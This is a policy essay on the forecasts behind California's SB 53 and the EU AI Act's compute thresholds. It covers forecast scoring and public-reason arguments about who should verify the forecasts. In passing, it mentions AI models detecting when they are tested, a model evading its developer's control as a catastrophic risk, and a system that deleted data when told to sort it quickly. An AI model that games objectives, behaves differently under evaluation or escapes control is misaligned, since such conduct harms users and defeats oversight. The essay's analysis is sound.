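# Who should verify the empirical forecasts underlying frontier AI rules

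## What frontier AI rules assume about the future

Frontier AI rules are laws that place duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Typical duties are to publish a safety plan, assess the risk of a catastrophe and report serious incidents. Lawmakers in California and the European Union wrote such rules before the worst harms they had in mind had occurred, so the case for the rules depends on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do, what damage may follow, and how much of it a law can prevent. People disagree about how good such forecasts must be before a state may act on them, and about who should check them.

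### Two California bills

In 2024 the California Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that it covered models according to the cost and amount of computation used to build them. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security".

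Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, rejected the charge that it had no basis in empirical evidence. In a statement published by the California State Senate, he said that leading AI researchers had helped draft the bill. Newsom never said how much evidence would have been enough.

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom had enlisted Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, and others to work on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models. In the resulting June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out eight principles for policymakers but did not predict how fast capabilities would advance. They noted that experts disagreed on whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and that each view had some evidence behind it.

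Their main contribution concerned what may count as evidence of a harm that has not yet happened. In medicine, one can insist on randomised trials. The science of testing AI systems is too immature for that, so they accept a wider range of evidence: modelling and simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), comparison with historical cases, and theoretical reasoning. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. This example makes AI forecasting look somewhat more reliable than it is, because physicists could predict the explosion from a well-tested theory, and nobody has a comparable theory of what a larger AI model will do.

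Bommasani and colleagues use the internet, tobacco and oil as historical cases. In their account of the oil case, researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83 percent while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Outsiders did not have access to the company's forecasts. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should use industry's expertise and have third parties verify its claims, though they add that AI companies need not share the oil companies' motives. In all three cases, the people who gave the warning turned out to be right. Including false alarms would lead to a more mixed conclusion about acting on predictions.

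Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) cite the expert report by name. The new law is much lighter than the vetoed bill. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the same office regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Much of this amounts to an evidence-seeking rule, one whose main purpose is to produce information about risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise describes it as a way to gather the evidence that later regulation would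 need.

### Four premises

An empirical premise is a factual claim that a rule's justification depends on. SB 53 depends on four kinds, which are easy to confuse.

One premise is about what AI systems can do now. The California Legislature found that the expert report and its own hearings reflected advances in AI capabilities that could pose catastrophic risk. That finding rests on measurements, such as a result Bommasani and colleagues cite in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Outsiders can in principle repeat a test like this, which makes present capability the easiest premise to check. But exam-style scores may be a poor proxy for what a model does in use, and models can often detect when they are being tested. Such evidence also goes out of date quickly. Bommasani and colleagues had to strengthen their account of weapons-related risk between the March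 2025 draft of their report and the final text in June.

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a later date. Lawmakers recorded a concern that advanced systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks", and added that models from smaller companies may pose such risks in future. They gave no date or probability for either. Companies are sometimes a little more specific. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross its own "high" threshold for biological risk in the near future (quoted in Bommasani et al.).

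Frontier AI rules also depend on forecasts about harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. This fits the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to look at marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what search engines and other older technologies already allow. Several steps separate capability from harm. With a weapon, someone has to want to use the model this way, obtain materials,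 succeed in the laboratory and get past any defences. Experts who agree about what the models can do still disagree about these steps, and some put societal-scale harm decades away while others think it could come within months.

The last premise is about what the rule itself will change. The California Legislature found that timely incident reports would let the government monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge. This is a causal forecast, since it compares California with the law to California without it. There are reasons to doubt it. Bommasani and colleagues mention low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse vaccine reactions, and widespread noncompliance with a New York AI law that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Late in the passage of SB 53, legislators also narrowed certain categories of reportable incident to those that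 cause actual harm, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. Fewer near misses will therefore be reported, although they would be the most useful evidence for estimating the chance of something worse.

In vetoing the bill, Newsom questioned a capability forecast when he asked for a trajectory analysis, and he questioned whether the bill would work when he warned of a false sense of security. Even an excellent trajectory analysis could not have settled whether the bill would work.

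It also shows how doubt accumulates. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance of holding if the earlier ones do gives all four together only a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A rule can still be justified at those odds. An inexpensive disclosure requirement may be worth having even at much worse odds, while a ban on training large models might not be. People disagree about how much evidence each kind of rule requires, and Newsom's expert group did not settle the question.

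### The forecast inside a compute threshold

A rule for frontier AI has to define which models are at the frontier. Legislators have mostly done so with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step on a computer. A compute threshold contains a forecast, even though it looks like a plain measurement.

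The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes that it has them once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, version consolidated on 27 July 2026). In the Act's preamble, EU lawmakers defined high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and called computation "one of the relevant approximations" for them (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). They wanted thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

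The legal definition moves with the frontier, but the number stays fixed until somebody changes it. Anyone who relies on the number is predicting that, until then, the models above it will be the ones near the frontier.

Rules that apply early in a model's development can't rely on capability tests, because test results exist only once the model does, and effects on society appear only after release. A developer can estimate training computation before training starts, as Bommasani and colleagues explain, but the earlier a quantity is known, the more has to be predicted from it. SB 53 goes furthest in applying early. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" that much. A company can therefore fall under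 the law because of a model it has not finished.

The prediction can fail in two directions. Bommasani and colleagues report an estimate that training computation for leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that pace the frontier rises tenfold in roughly 20 months (log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.66 years), and many ordinary models would then exceed a threshold set at today's frontier. A dangerous model could also fall below the threshold, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less training, and some of the recent gains come from computation spent while a model is answering, which a training threshold doesn't count. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute should never be the only criterion and works best, if legislators use it at all, as a first filter that is easy to apply.

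Both laws go some way towards this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that might qualify. California reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, even though the expert group had cautioned against the usual company-level measures. The Legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk, which may require new legislation.

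The provisions for revising the numbers differ more. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the European thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself, so it can act quickly, but it has no fixed date by which to act. In California, under section 22757.14 of the code as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. But the department can only recommend changes, and changing the number requires a new statute.

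The European experience so far is not encouraging. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold and that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report, supported a revision. That October, the Commission's research centre published six studies on how the Act regulates general-purpose models, including its training-compute thresholds, according to *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (MLex, 2025). In April 2026, Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that he expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. The consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the threshold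 at 10^25. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold partly to ease the burden on local firms, so a revision would not only have corrected a forecast.

### What a check is a check of

A rule is legitimate if the state is entitled to impose it, even if the rule is unwise. Suppose SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations proves a hopeless predictor of danger. SB 53 would then be a poor law, but an elected legislature passed it and a governor signed it, so on an ordinary view of democratic authority companies would still have to obey it until someone repealed it. A rule based on excellent forecasts would still lack legitimacy if the body imposing it had no authority. Newsom's demand that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" may be advice about making good law, or it may be a condition on the state's right to coerce anyone. The second is a much stronger claim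 and needs its own argument.

A compliance audit is likewise different from a check of the forecast behind a rule. An earlier version of SB 53, as a committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes it, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 onwards. The auditors would have assessed whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. A company could pass every such audit while its protocol tracked the wrong danger, or set its alarm at a level of capability well past the point of harm. It could also fail an audit over paperwork when every forecast in the protocol was sound. The enacted law has no audit duty; large developers instead describe how they use third parties. (California returned to auditors with further legislation in 2026.)

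SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A reasonable, good-faith forecast that turns out wrong therefore doesn't violate this prohibition. This seems right, since penalizing errors would discourage companies from making forecasts. But it also means that enforcing the law won't, by itself, show which developers' forecasts are accurate.

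A checker can assess a forecast by looking at its outcome, its method, its data or the forecaster's record. OpenAI's expectation about biological risk illustrates each. Checking the outcome means waiting to see whether a model crosses the threshold, but "the near future" has no closing date, and OpenAI itself decides what counts as crossing. Checking the method means asking whether the inference from past results to future ones is sound, for instance whether the trend has enough points and whether the tests measure what a novice could really do in a laboratory. Checking the data means repeating the tests or inspecting the raw results, which an outsider can't do without access to the model. Checking the record means comparing the company's earlier forecasts with what happened.

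These checks become available at different times. The outcome of ExxonMobil's climate projections became known only decades later, after the decisions it might have informed. An independent scientist could have examined the method and data immediately if the company had opened its files. The outcome may never show whether a premise about what a rule will change was correct. If no catastrophe follows SB 53, that would be consistent either with the law having worked or with the danger never having existed.

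### Scoring a forecaster

Checking an author's record requires a way to score forecasts. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. The logarithmic score, as used here, is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

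In a hypothetical example, three people forecast four questions of the form "Will any AI model pass this test by December?" The answer turns out to be yes for three questions and no for one. Ana gives yes a 75 percent chance every time, Ben gives it 99 percent, and a third person, who knows nothing, gives it 50 percent.

| Forecaster | Probability on each question | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
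|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75% | 0.188 | 0.56 |
| Ben | 99% | 0.245 | 1.16 |
| Know-nothing | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Ana's forecasts missed by 0.25 three times and by 0.75 once, so her Brier score is (3 × 0.0625 + 0.5625) ÷ 4 = 0.188. Her logarithmic score is −(3 × ln 0.75 + ln 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.56. Ben was nearly right three times and badly wrong once. His Brier score is still slightly better than the know-nothing's, but his logarithmic score is far worse because that score penalizes confident errors heavily. If he had said 100 percent, his logarithmic score would have been infinite.

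Ana is perfectly calibrated in this example, though four questions are far too few to show that she is calibrated in general. Her calibration also doesn't make her very useful, because she could not tell which event would not happen. A forecaster who gave 95 percent to the three events that happened and 5 percent to the other would have a Brier score of 0.0025.

Scores of this kind work well for capability forecasts, where questions are plentiful and resolve within months, but much less well for tail risks, which are very unlikely events with very large consequences. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, a difference that could determine whether a law is worth its cost. After a year without a catastrophe, their Brier scores would be 0.0001 and 0.000001, and it would take centuries of such years to tell with any confidence which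 expert was right.

One view is that the public must be able to check a forecast before the state uses it to justify coercion. An opposing view is that governments may have to act before anybody can verify the forecasts they rely on. Proposals for who should check forecasts fall into four groups: scientific panels and government institutes; private verifiers licensed by the state; forecasting tournaments, markets and model forecasts; and courts, legislatures and citizens. Much depends on how well AI forecasts can be checked in practice, and on whether a checker can have inside access to an AI company and remain independent of it.

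## The case for requiring forecasts that the public can check

Philosophers use the term public reason for the doctrine that a state must justify coercive rules by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. If the doctrine is right, Newsom's demand for evidence is more than advice about good law. Philosophers developed it mainly with religion in mind. A government that closes shops on Sundays because God commands it gives an atheist no reason he could accept, even if God did command it. Some critics of AI regulation think that a forecast, even a correct one, can also fail to give citizens a reason they could accept.

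### Rawls and uncontroversial science

The best-known version of public reason comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He thought that free people would go on disagreeing about religion, morality and philosophy however well they reasoned, because the evidence is complex, the concepts are vague and everyone's experience is different. He called these sources of disagreement the burdens of judgment. A citizen can be wrong about a great deal and still be reasonable in his sense, as long as she is willing to cooperate with others on fair terms and doesn't ask them to live under basic political principles that only her own worldview supports.

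Citizens like this still need facts to argue from. Rawls allowed them common sense and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". *Scientific standards in public reason* (Jønch-Clausen and Kappel, 2014) attributes two reasons to him. First, without agreed ways of establishing facts, public reason couldn't settle much. People who agree about equal opportunity, for instance, can't tell what it requires of schools until they know something about how schools work. Second, Rawls thought science was suitably public, because citizens can generally examine its evidence, which they can't do with a private revelation, and its results don't presuppose any particular religion or philosophy.

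He didn't say whose disagreement makes science controversial. If any religious group's objection is enough, very little science counts as uncontroversial. If only scientists' disagreement counts, the state can coerce people based on findings they reject, which public reason was supposed to prevent. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel settle on wide but not universal acceptance among both scientists and the public. By that standard, evolution could be uncontroversial in one democracy and controversial in another.

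Even on this generous reading, Jønch-Clausen and Kappel can't find anything in Rawls's theory that entitles him to favour accepted science over the minority who reject it. Science makes public reason more workable, but that gives a dissenter no reason to accept its findings. Its evidence isn't really open to everyone, because few people can assess the case for human-caused climate change themselves. Rawls might reply that people who deny established science are unreasonable. But he made reasonableness mainly a moral quality, and someone can be wrong about evolution while being scrupulously fair to her fellow citizens. He might also say that science belongs to democratic culture. Jønch-Clausen and Kappel agree, but they don't think it belongs in the way religious toleration does, because a democracy needs toleration to secure liberty and equality but can survive some citizens' rejecting a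 scientific finding. Their *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* (2016) also concludes that Rawls has no viable justification for the clause.

Rawls set a low bar for being a reasonable person, so that the state would treat as many people as possible as equals, but he set a higher bar for the facts those people may cite. That mismatch is a problem for his doctrine even if science is reliable. He also meant public reason for fundamental political questions, such as which basic rights people have. A law that makes AI companies report incidents doesn't raise such a question, so using public reason against it requires extending the doctrine to ordinary legislation.

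### Consensus as the test

Kappel (2021), in *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection*, later defended a stricter and clearer rule, which is roughly that a factual claim relevant to policy is part of public reason if and only if the experts in the relevant, well-functioning scientific institutions agree on it. Climate sceptics can't veto a carbon tax by disputing the science, because the public's opinion no longer matters. A government also can't base a coercive rule on a claim that the scientists themselves dispute. Kappel admits that some rational and well-informed people may not accept this test, but he insists on it because he thinks it is philosophically well motivated, a position he calls "dogmatism". This gives up part of what made public reason attractive, which was that every reasonable person could accept the basis on which the state coerces them.

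Few of the premises behind frontier AI rules, across all four kinds, pass Kappel's test. Some claims about what present systems can do might pass, such as a score on a published benchmark that several independent groups have reproduced. Forecasts of capability and of harm mostly fail, since experts are divided on both. It is hard to name any scientific institution with a settled view on whether a given rule will work.

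It is also unclear whom to ask. Machine learning researchers know how the models work, biologists know what it takes to make a weapon, and neither group has any special training in forecasting. Kappel described this difficulty in an earlier chapter, *Factual disagreement and political legitimacy* (2014). People who have long disagreed about a fact usually also disagree about who the experts are, and he argues that they must if both sides are to remain rational and go on disagreeing. Voting on the facts doesn't help, because each side will think the other's voters have been misled. He concludes that no account of legitimacy works in every realistic case of factual disagreement. He considers treating legitimacy as a strong reason for a policy when some option has it, and deciding on other grounds, such as expected benefit or fairness, when none does. A legislator who took this approach to AI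 rules would not need to wait for the experts to agree.

The consensus test excludes reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones, because experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Under public reason, whoever wants to coerce bears the burden of justification, so if both forecasts are inadmissible, the result is no rule. That result depends more on a view about liberty than on any view about AI. Legislators could try to avoid this result by weakening the forecast until everyone accepts it. Most experts would probably agree that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, but people can say that of many technologies, and such a weak forecast doesn't favour one rule over another.

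Bellolio (2019), in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism*, suggests a looser test, excluding only claims that reject established scientific facts. Young-Earth creationism fails this test, but the theories of the biologists Gould and Wilson pass, even if most of their colleagues reject them. Because there are hardly any established facts about the future of AI to deny, nearly every AI forecast would also pass, from the most alarming to the most reassuring, and a legislature could pick whichever one suited it.

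*Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* (Badano and Bonotti, 2020) offers a more promising test. It requires citizens to share the standards by which they judge a claim, but not to agree on the claim itself. Someone's reason counts as public if she makes no gross error by those standards, such as ignoring an obvious counterexample to her own generalisation. The paper takes an example from the philosopher Kevin Vallier: climate scientists agree on the scientific method but disagree about the models that produce specific predictions. A disputed forecast can therefore be a public reason, which makes this test much better suited to AI than a demand for consensus.

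Badano and Bonotti add that people must agree that the standards apply to the subject in question. Many agnostics accept the logical analysis of concepts in mathematics but deny that it can establish anything about God, so a logical proof of God's existence doesn't rest on a standard they share with believers. AI forecasters and their critics have a very similar dispute about probability, discussed below.

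Their test also doesn't require that ordinary people can check a claim today. It's enough that they could have learned to if they had spent their lives studying the climate. This is sensible, because people have to specialise. But a forecast fails the test if a company keeps the data behind it private, since no amount of study would enable an outsider to check it.

### Why facts need justifying too

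All these tests assume that the state owes people a justification of its factual claims. Most philosophers in this tradition have concentrated on moral principles, but Bellolio (2025) argues in *The Liberal Duty of Factual Justification* that anyone who thinks the state must publicly justify the moral premises of a coercive rule should think the same of its empirical premises.

Bellolio answers two objections to holding factual claims to the standards of public reason. The first is that facts matter too little to people to need this. The philosopher Harry Brighouse argued that substantially revising one's moral beliefs changes one's identity, while revising one's empirical beliefs does not. Bellolio replies that if public reason doesn't constrain factual claims, a president who refuses to act on climate change because he thinks it a hoax has broken no rule of public justification. The second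 objection is that facts are easy to settle because people know whom to ask. They go to a doctor about an illness and an engineer about a bridge, and nobody calls an astronomer biased for ignoring the Flat Earth Society.

Bellolio disputes the idea that facts matter too little by arguing that people can't separate their factual beliefs from their values and identities. He calls this the Inseparability Argument. In the United States, for example, someone's opinion on climate change tends to go with her opinions on abortion, guns and immigration, and she may lose her friends' respect if she changes her mind about climate change.

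Bellolio's Equivalence of Public Reasons Argument works even if people can separate facts from values. A policy needs premises of both kinds, and sometimes the factual one is decisive. Bellolio takes from Kappel the case of two people whose values give them no reason to disagree about a policy, but who do so because they disagree about one fact. Whatever settles that fact also settles what the state will make them do, so it would be strange to require a justification for every premise except that one. Bellolio also borrows an example from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. For centuries the Catholic Church based a claim to rule western Europe on a decree supposedly issued by the emperor Constantine. The claim collapsed when scholars showed that someone at the papal court had forged the decree in the eighth century, although nobody had refuted the moral premise that people should respect ancient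 decrees.

The Argument from Epistemic Pluralism answers the objection that facts are easy to settle. Citizens disagree about what counts as reliable knowledge and whom to trust, as well as about how to live. Bellolio relies on the philosopher Neil Levy, who argues that conservatives who reject the expert view on global warming reason no worse than liberals who accept it. In Levy's view, both groups defer to people they have grounds to trust, but the liberals have been luckier in whom they trust. Bellolio concludes that the unlucky group is still entitled to a justification, though the law need not accommodate its beliefs.

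This last step is contentious when it protects people who deny climate change, because a critic can say that they had every opportunity to find out and that the state did enough by publishing the science. AI is an easier case for Bellolio than the ones he discusses. AI experts disagree with each other, so the state has no settled authority to cite, and the objection that facts are easy to settle fails even without epistemic pluralism. The equivalence argument applies just as well to AI, since hardly anyone in the debate over frontier AI is indifferent to mass casualties, and much of the disagreement is about how likely they are.

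However, Bellolio's argument might not go as far as a critic of AI regulation would like. He argues that the state has a duty to justify its rules but leaves open how it can fulfil that duty, including whether agreement among scientists would be enough. The duty also doesn't set a standard of proof. A legislature that published the forecasts it relied on, with the evidence and reasoning behind them, might well have met the duty even if half the country remained unconvinced. People who disagreed could at least identify which step in the argument they rejected.

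### The argument against extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this principle to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which objects to governments' using estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They start from the premise that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A policymaker who acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, which is possible only if the forecaster has explained it first. A forecaster owes no explanation when nobody has to act on the forecast, as when someone picks a horse in the Kentucky Derby.

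They then claim that past cases, theory and the forecaster's judgement are basically the only ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and argue that none of them works for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which one estimates a probability. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. They suggest that changing the class for car accidents might move the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. A Greek exit from the eurozone would have been the first of its kind, but a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from a treaty. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction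 of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur and how much dust they would throw up. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions in these estimates far more tenuous than any in asteroid modelling, and point out that the estimates do not address loss of control.

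The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. A forecaster who can't explain her number may still deserve trust if she has often been right before. But skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting something that has nothing in common with them, and Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that an ordinary track record can't reveal whether someone habitually overestimates very rare events. Averaging many forecasts doesn't solve this if the forecasters share the same biases. In the most elaborate tournament on the subject, estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more even after months of discussion, and follow-up research traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. This lends some support to Bellolio's claim that people's factual beliefs are hard to separate from the rest of their outlook.

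The conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them for their own decisions. They also think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because forecasters can build up a relevant record, but they object that a question clear enough to check may be too narrow to matter. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast and thought it meant little for policy. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to base rules on forecasts that the public can check, since the easiest way to make a forecast checkable is to make it about something less important.

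The argument is convincing about precise numbers. If one expert says 10 percent and another says 0.01 percent, and neither can show where the number came from, a legislature can't honestly tell the public that the risk is 10 percent. The argument is less convincing as a reason to ignore the risk. A reasonable person can reject any particular estimate, but it's much harder for her to be confident that the risk is negligible, because she has no reference class or theory to support that either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is tiny.

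Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with forecasters resembles the agnostic's disagreement with the theologian in Badano and Bonotti's example. Both sides accept probabilities for car accidents and elections, but they disagree about whether the method extends to an event as unusual as extinction. If sharing a standard includes agreeing on where it applies, an extinction probability fails the accessibility test, even though that test is far more lenient than Kappel's. The analogy is imperfect because many agnostics think no conceivable argument could settle whether God exists, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor call their objection empirical. They allow that better evidence could in theory make such forecasts usable, though they don't expect it to.

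They also apply their standard unevenly. They examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk of extinction but set aside most of the reasons forecasters might underestimate it. They defend this by saying that people use high estimates to justify restrictions, so those are the estimates that need justifying. This follows from their premise about legitimacy. But they also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and promise to argue for this in a later essay. This is another forecast about extinction, and as a reader objected in a comment below the essay, it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

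Another reader raised a point that may be more important for legislation, which is that a government can't work out from a probability of extinction what any particular law would change. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Even a flawless estimate of the chance of extinction would therefore not support the last of the four premises, which is about what the rule itself achieves.

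### Would the principle condemn too much law?

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, rejects the argument's first premise, that the state may never restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If that were true, he argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), a huge part of existing law would be invalid. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate or guess at the risks. He thinks only the most radical libertarian would make them wait for precise figures.

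Some philosophers accept that much law fails this test, and they take that as a criticism of the law. Bellolio reports that Brian Kogelmann and Stephen Stich criticise the modern administrative state because its agencies make coercive decisions that rest on natural and social science, and they hold that all citizens must be able to accept those scientific considerations as well. Most people will find it easier to believe that the test is too strict. It would forbid a health ministry to close schools in the first weeks of an epidemic because epidemiologists still disagreed about how the disease spread, which is not a plausible condition on legitimate government.

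Tokson also argues that forecasters can estimate the risk of extinction by breaking it into parts that do have precedents, estimating each part, and multiplying the results. AI already exceeds human ability in several narrow fields, which is relevant to whether it will do so generally. Existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend. For example, one system told to sort data quickly deleted the data. Humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate, which is relevant to what happens to a less capable species.

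This answers the reference class problem better than comparing AI directly with, say, the dodo, because each precedent only has to support one step. The precedents show that each step is possible, but they don't narrow the probabilities much, and multiplying the probabilities widens the remaining disagreement. If reasonable people could put each of the three steps anywhere between 5 and 50 percent, the product could be anywhere between 0.0125 and 12.5 percent, a thousandfold range. Tokson gives legislators a reason to take extinction seriously, but not a number they could defend to a sceptic.

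The best reply to Tokson's objection about existing law is in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, although their opening principle obscures it. They say that explanation matters more when a policy imposes heavy burdens, and more still when those burdens fall unevenly. For lower-stakes measures, they think it less important to satisfy every reasonable person. On this reading, a rule that burdens everyone lightly and equally can rest on a rough forecast, while a rule that takes a great deal from a few people needs a forecast that those people could examine and, if they were fair-minded, accept. Most existing regulation would meet this standard. Tokson concedes that AI is currently more uncertain than climate change, pandemics or genetic modification, so the standard could be harder to meet for a burdensome AI rule than for a comparable rule about emissions.

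The sliding scale creates a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. If more burdensome rules need more evidence, rules that might prevent greater harm should presumably need less. They resist this conclusion for extinction because they fear that so large a harm, however improbable, would justify almost any restriction, much as Pascal's wager would justify belief in any god who threatened infinite punishment. They are right that legislators shouldn't reason that way, but it doesn't follow that the size of the harm is irrelevant. Tokson can accept the sliding scale and still argue that AI regulation is justified, since he would have policymakers choose the option with the best worst case. The two sides would then agree that the state owes people an explanation, but still disagree about how to weigh errors.

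### A disclosure duty and an open-release ban

The sliding scale gives different results for different AI rules. A disclosure duty such as SB 53's needs fairly modest premises: developers know things about their models that the public doesn't, some of this bears on public safety, and the law will bring some of it out. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at zero could accept these premises, and might even welcome the reports because they could help show she was right. The heavier duties also fall only on companies with large revenues, which can afford them.

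Public reason also supports disclosure. If a government may impose costly rules only on the basis of forecasts that outsiders can check, somebody has to make the underlying data available, and companies have little reason to volunteer results that invite regulation. People who insist on checkable forecasts should therefore usually favour disclosure. They should also insist on checking whether the duty to disclose works. If California's emergency office has learned nothing useful from the reports after several years, the case for the duty will be much weaker, because it rests on the premise that disclosure brings out information.

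A ban on open releases is much harder to justify. In an open release, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Narayanan and Kapoor use restrictions on open releases as their example of a policy that imposes large and uneven burdens. Researchers and small companies that build on open models would lose a great deal, while a company selling access to a closed model would lose little and might gain customers. The argument succeeds here, because a government that justified these losses by a contested probability of extinction would not have given the losers a reason they could check.

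Such a ban could still be legitimate in some cases. Suppose several independent groups found that a particular model enabled people without scientific training to produce a dangerous pathogen, and that search engines and older models did not. A legislature could forbid the model's release because of its present capabilities and the danger it adds, without mentioning extinction. It would still have to show that the ban would achieve something, which it might not if people could download an equally capable model from abroad. Public checking would also be limited, because publishing the full test might teach people how to make the pathogen. A few trusted experts would have to examine the evidence for everyone else, and the public would have to be able to check those experts.

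Timing matters more for open releases than for disclosure. If a reporting duty comes too late, the legislature loses some years of information. But once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a government that waits for a forecast everyone can check may lose the chance to decide whether to restrict the release.

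## The case for acting before forecasts are verified

A government that decides not to regulate is also relying on a forecast. If it delays restricting open releases until everyone can check the danger, it assumes that no openly released model will cause serious harm in the meantime, or that the government could still respond usefully if one did. Nobody has verified that forecast either. People who favour early action therefore want legislators to compare two uncertain futures, one with the rule and one without it.

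Public reason favours not adopting the rule, because it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to coerce. Others place the burden on whoever creates the risk. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes a declaration to this effect from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. If the state bears the burden, a company may release a model until the state shows that it is dangerous, whereas a company that bears the burden must first show that its model is safe. When the evidence is too poor to show either, whether the company may release the model depends on who bears the burden, and evidence about AI can't settle who should.

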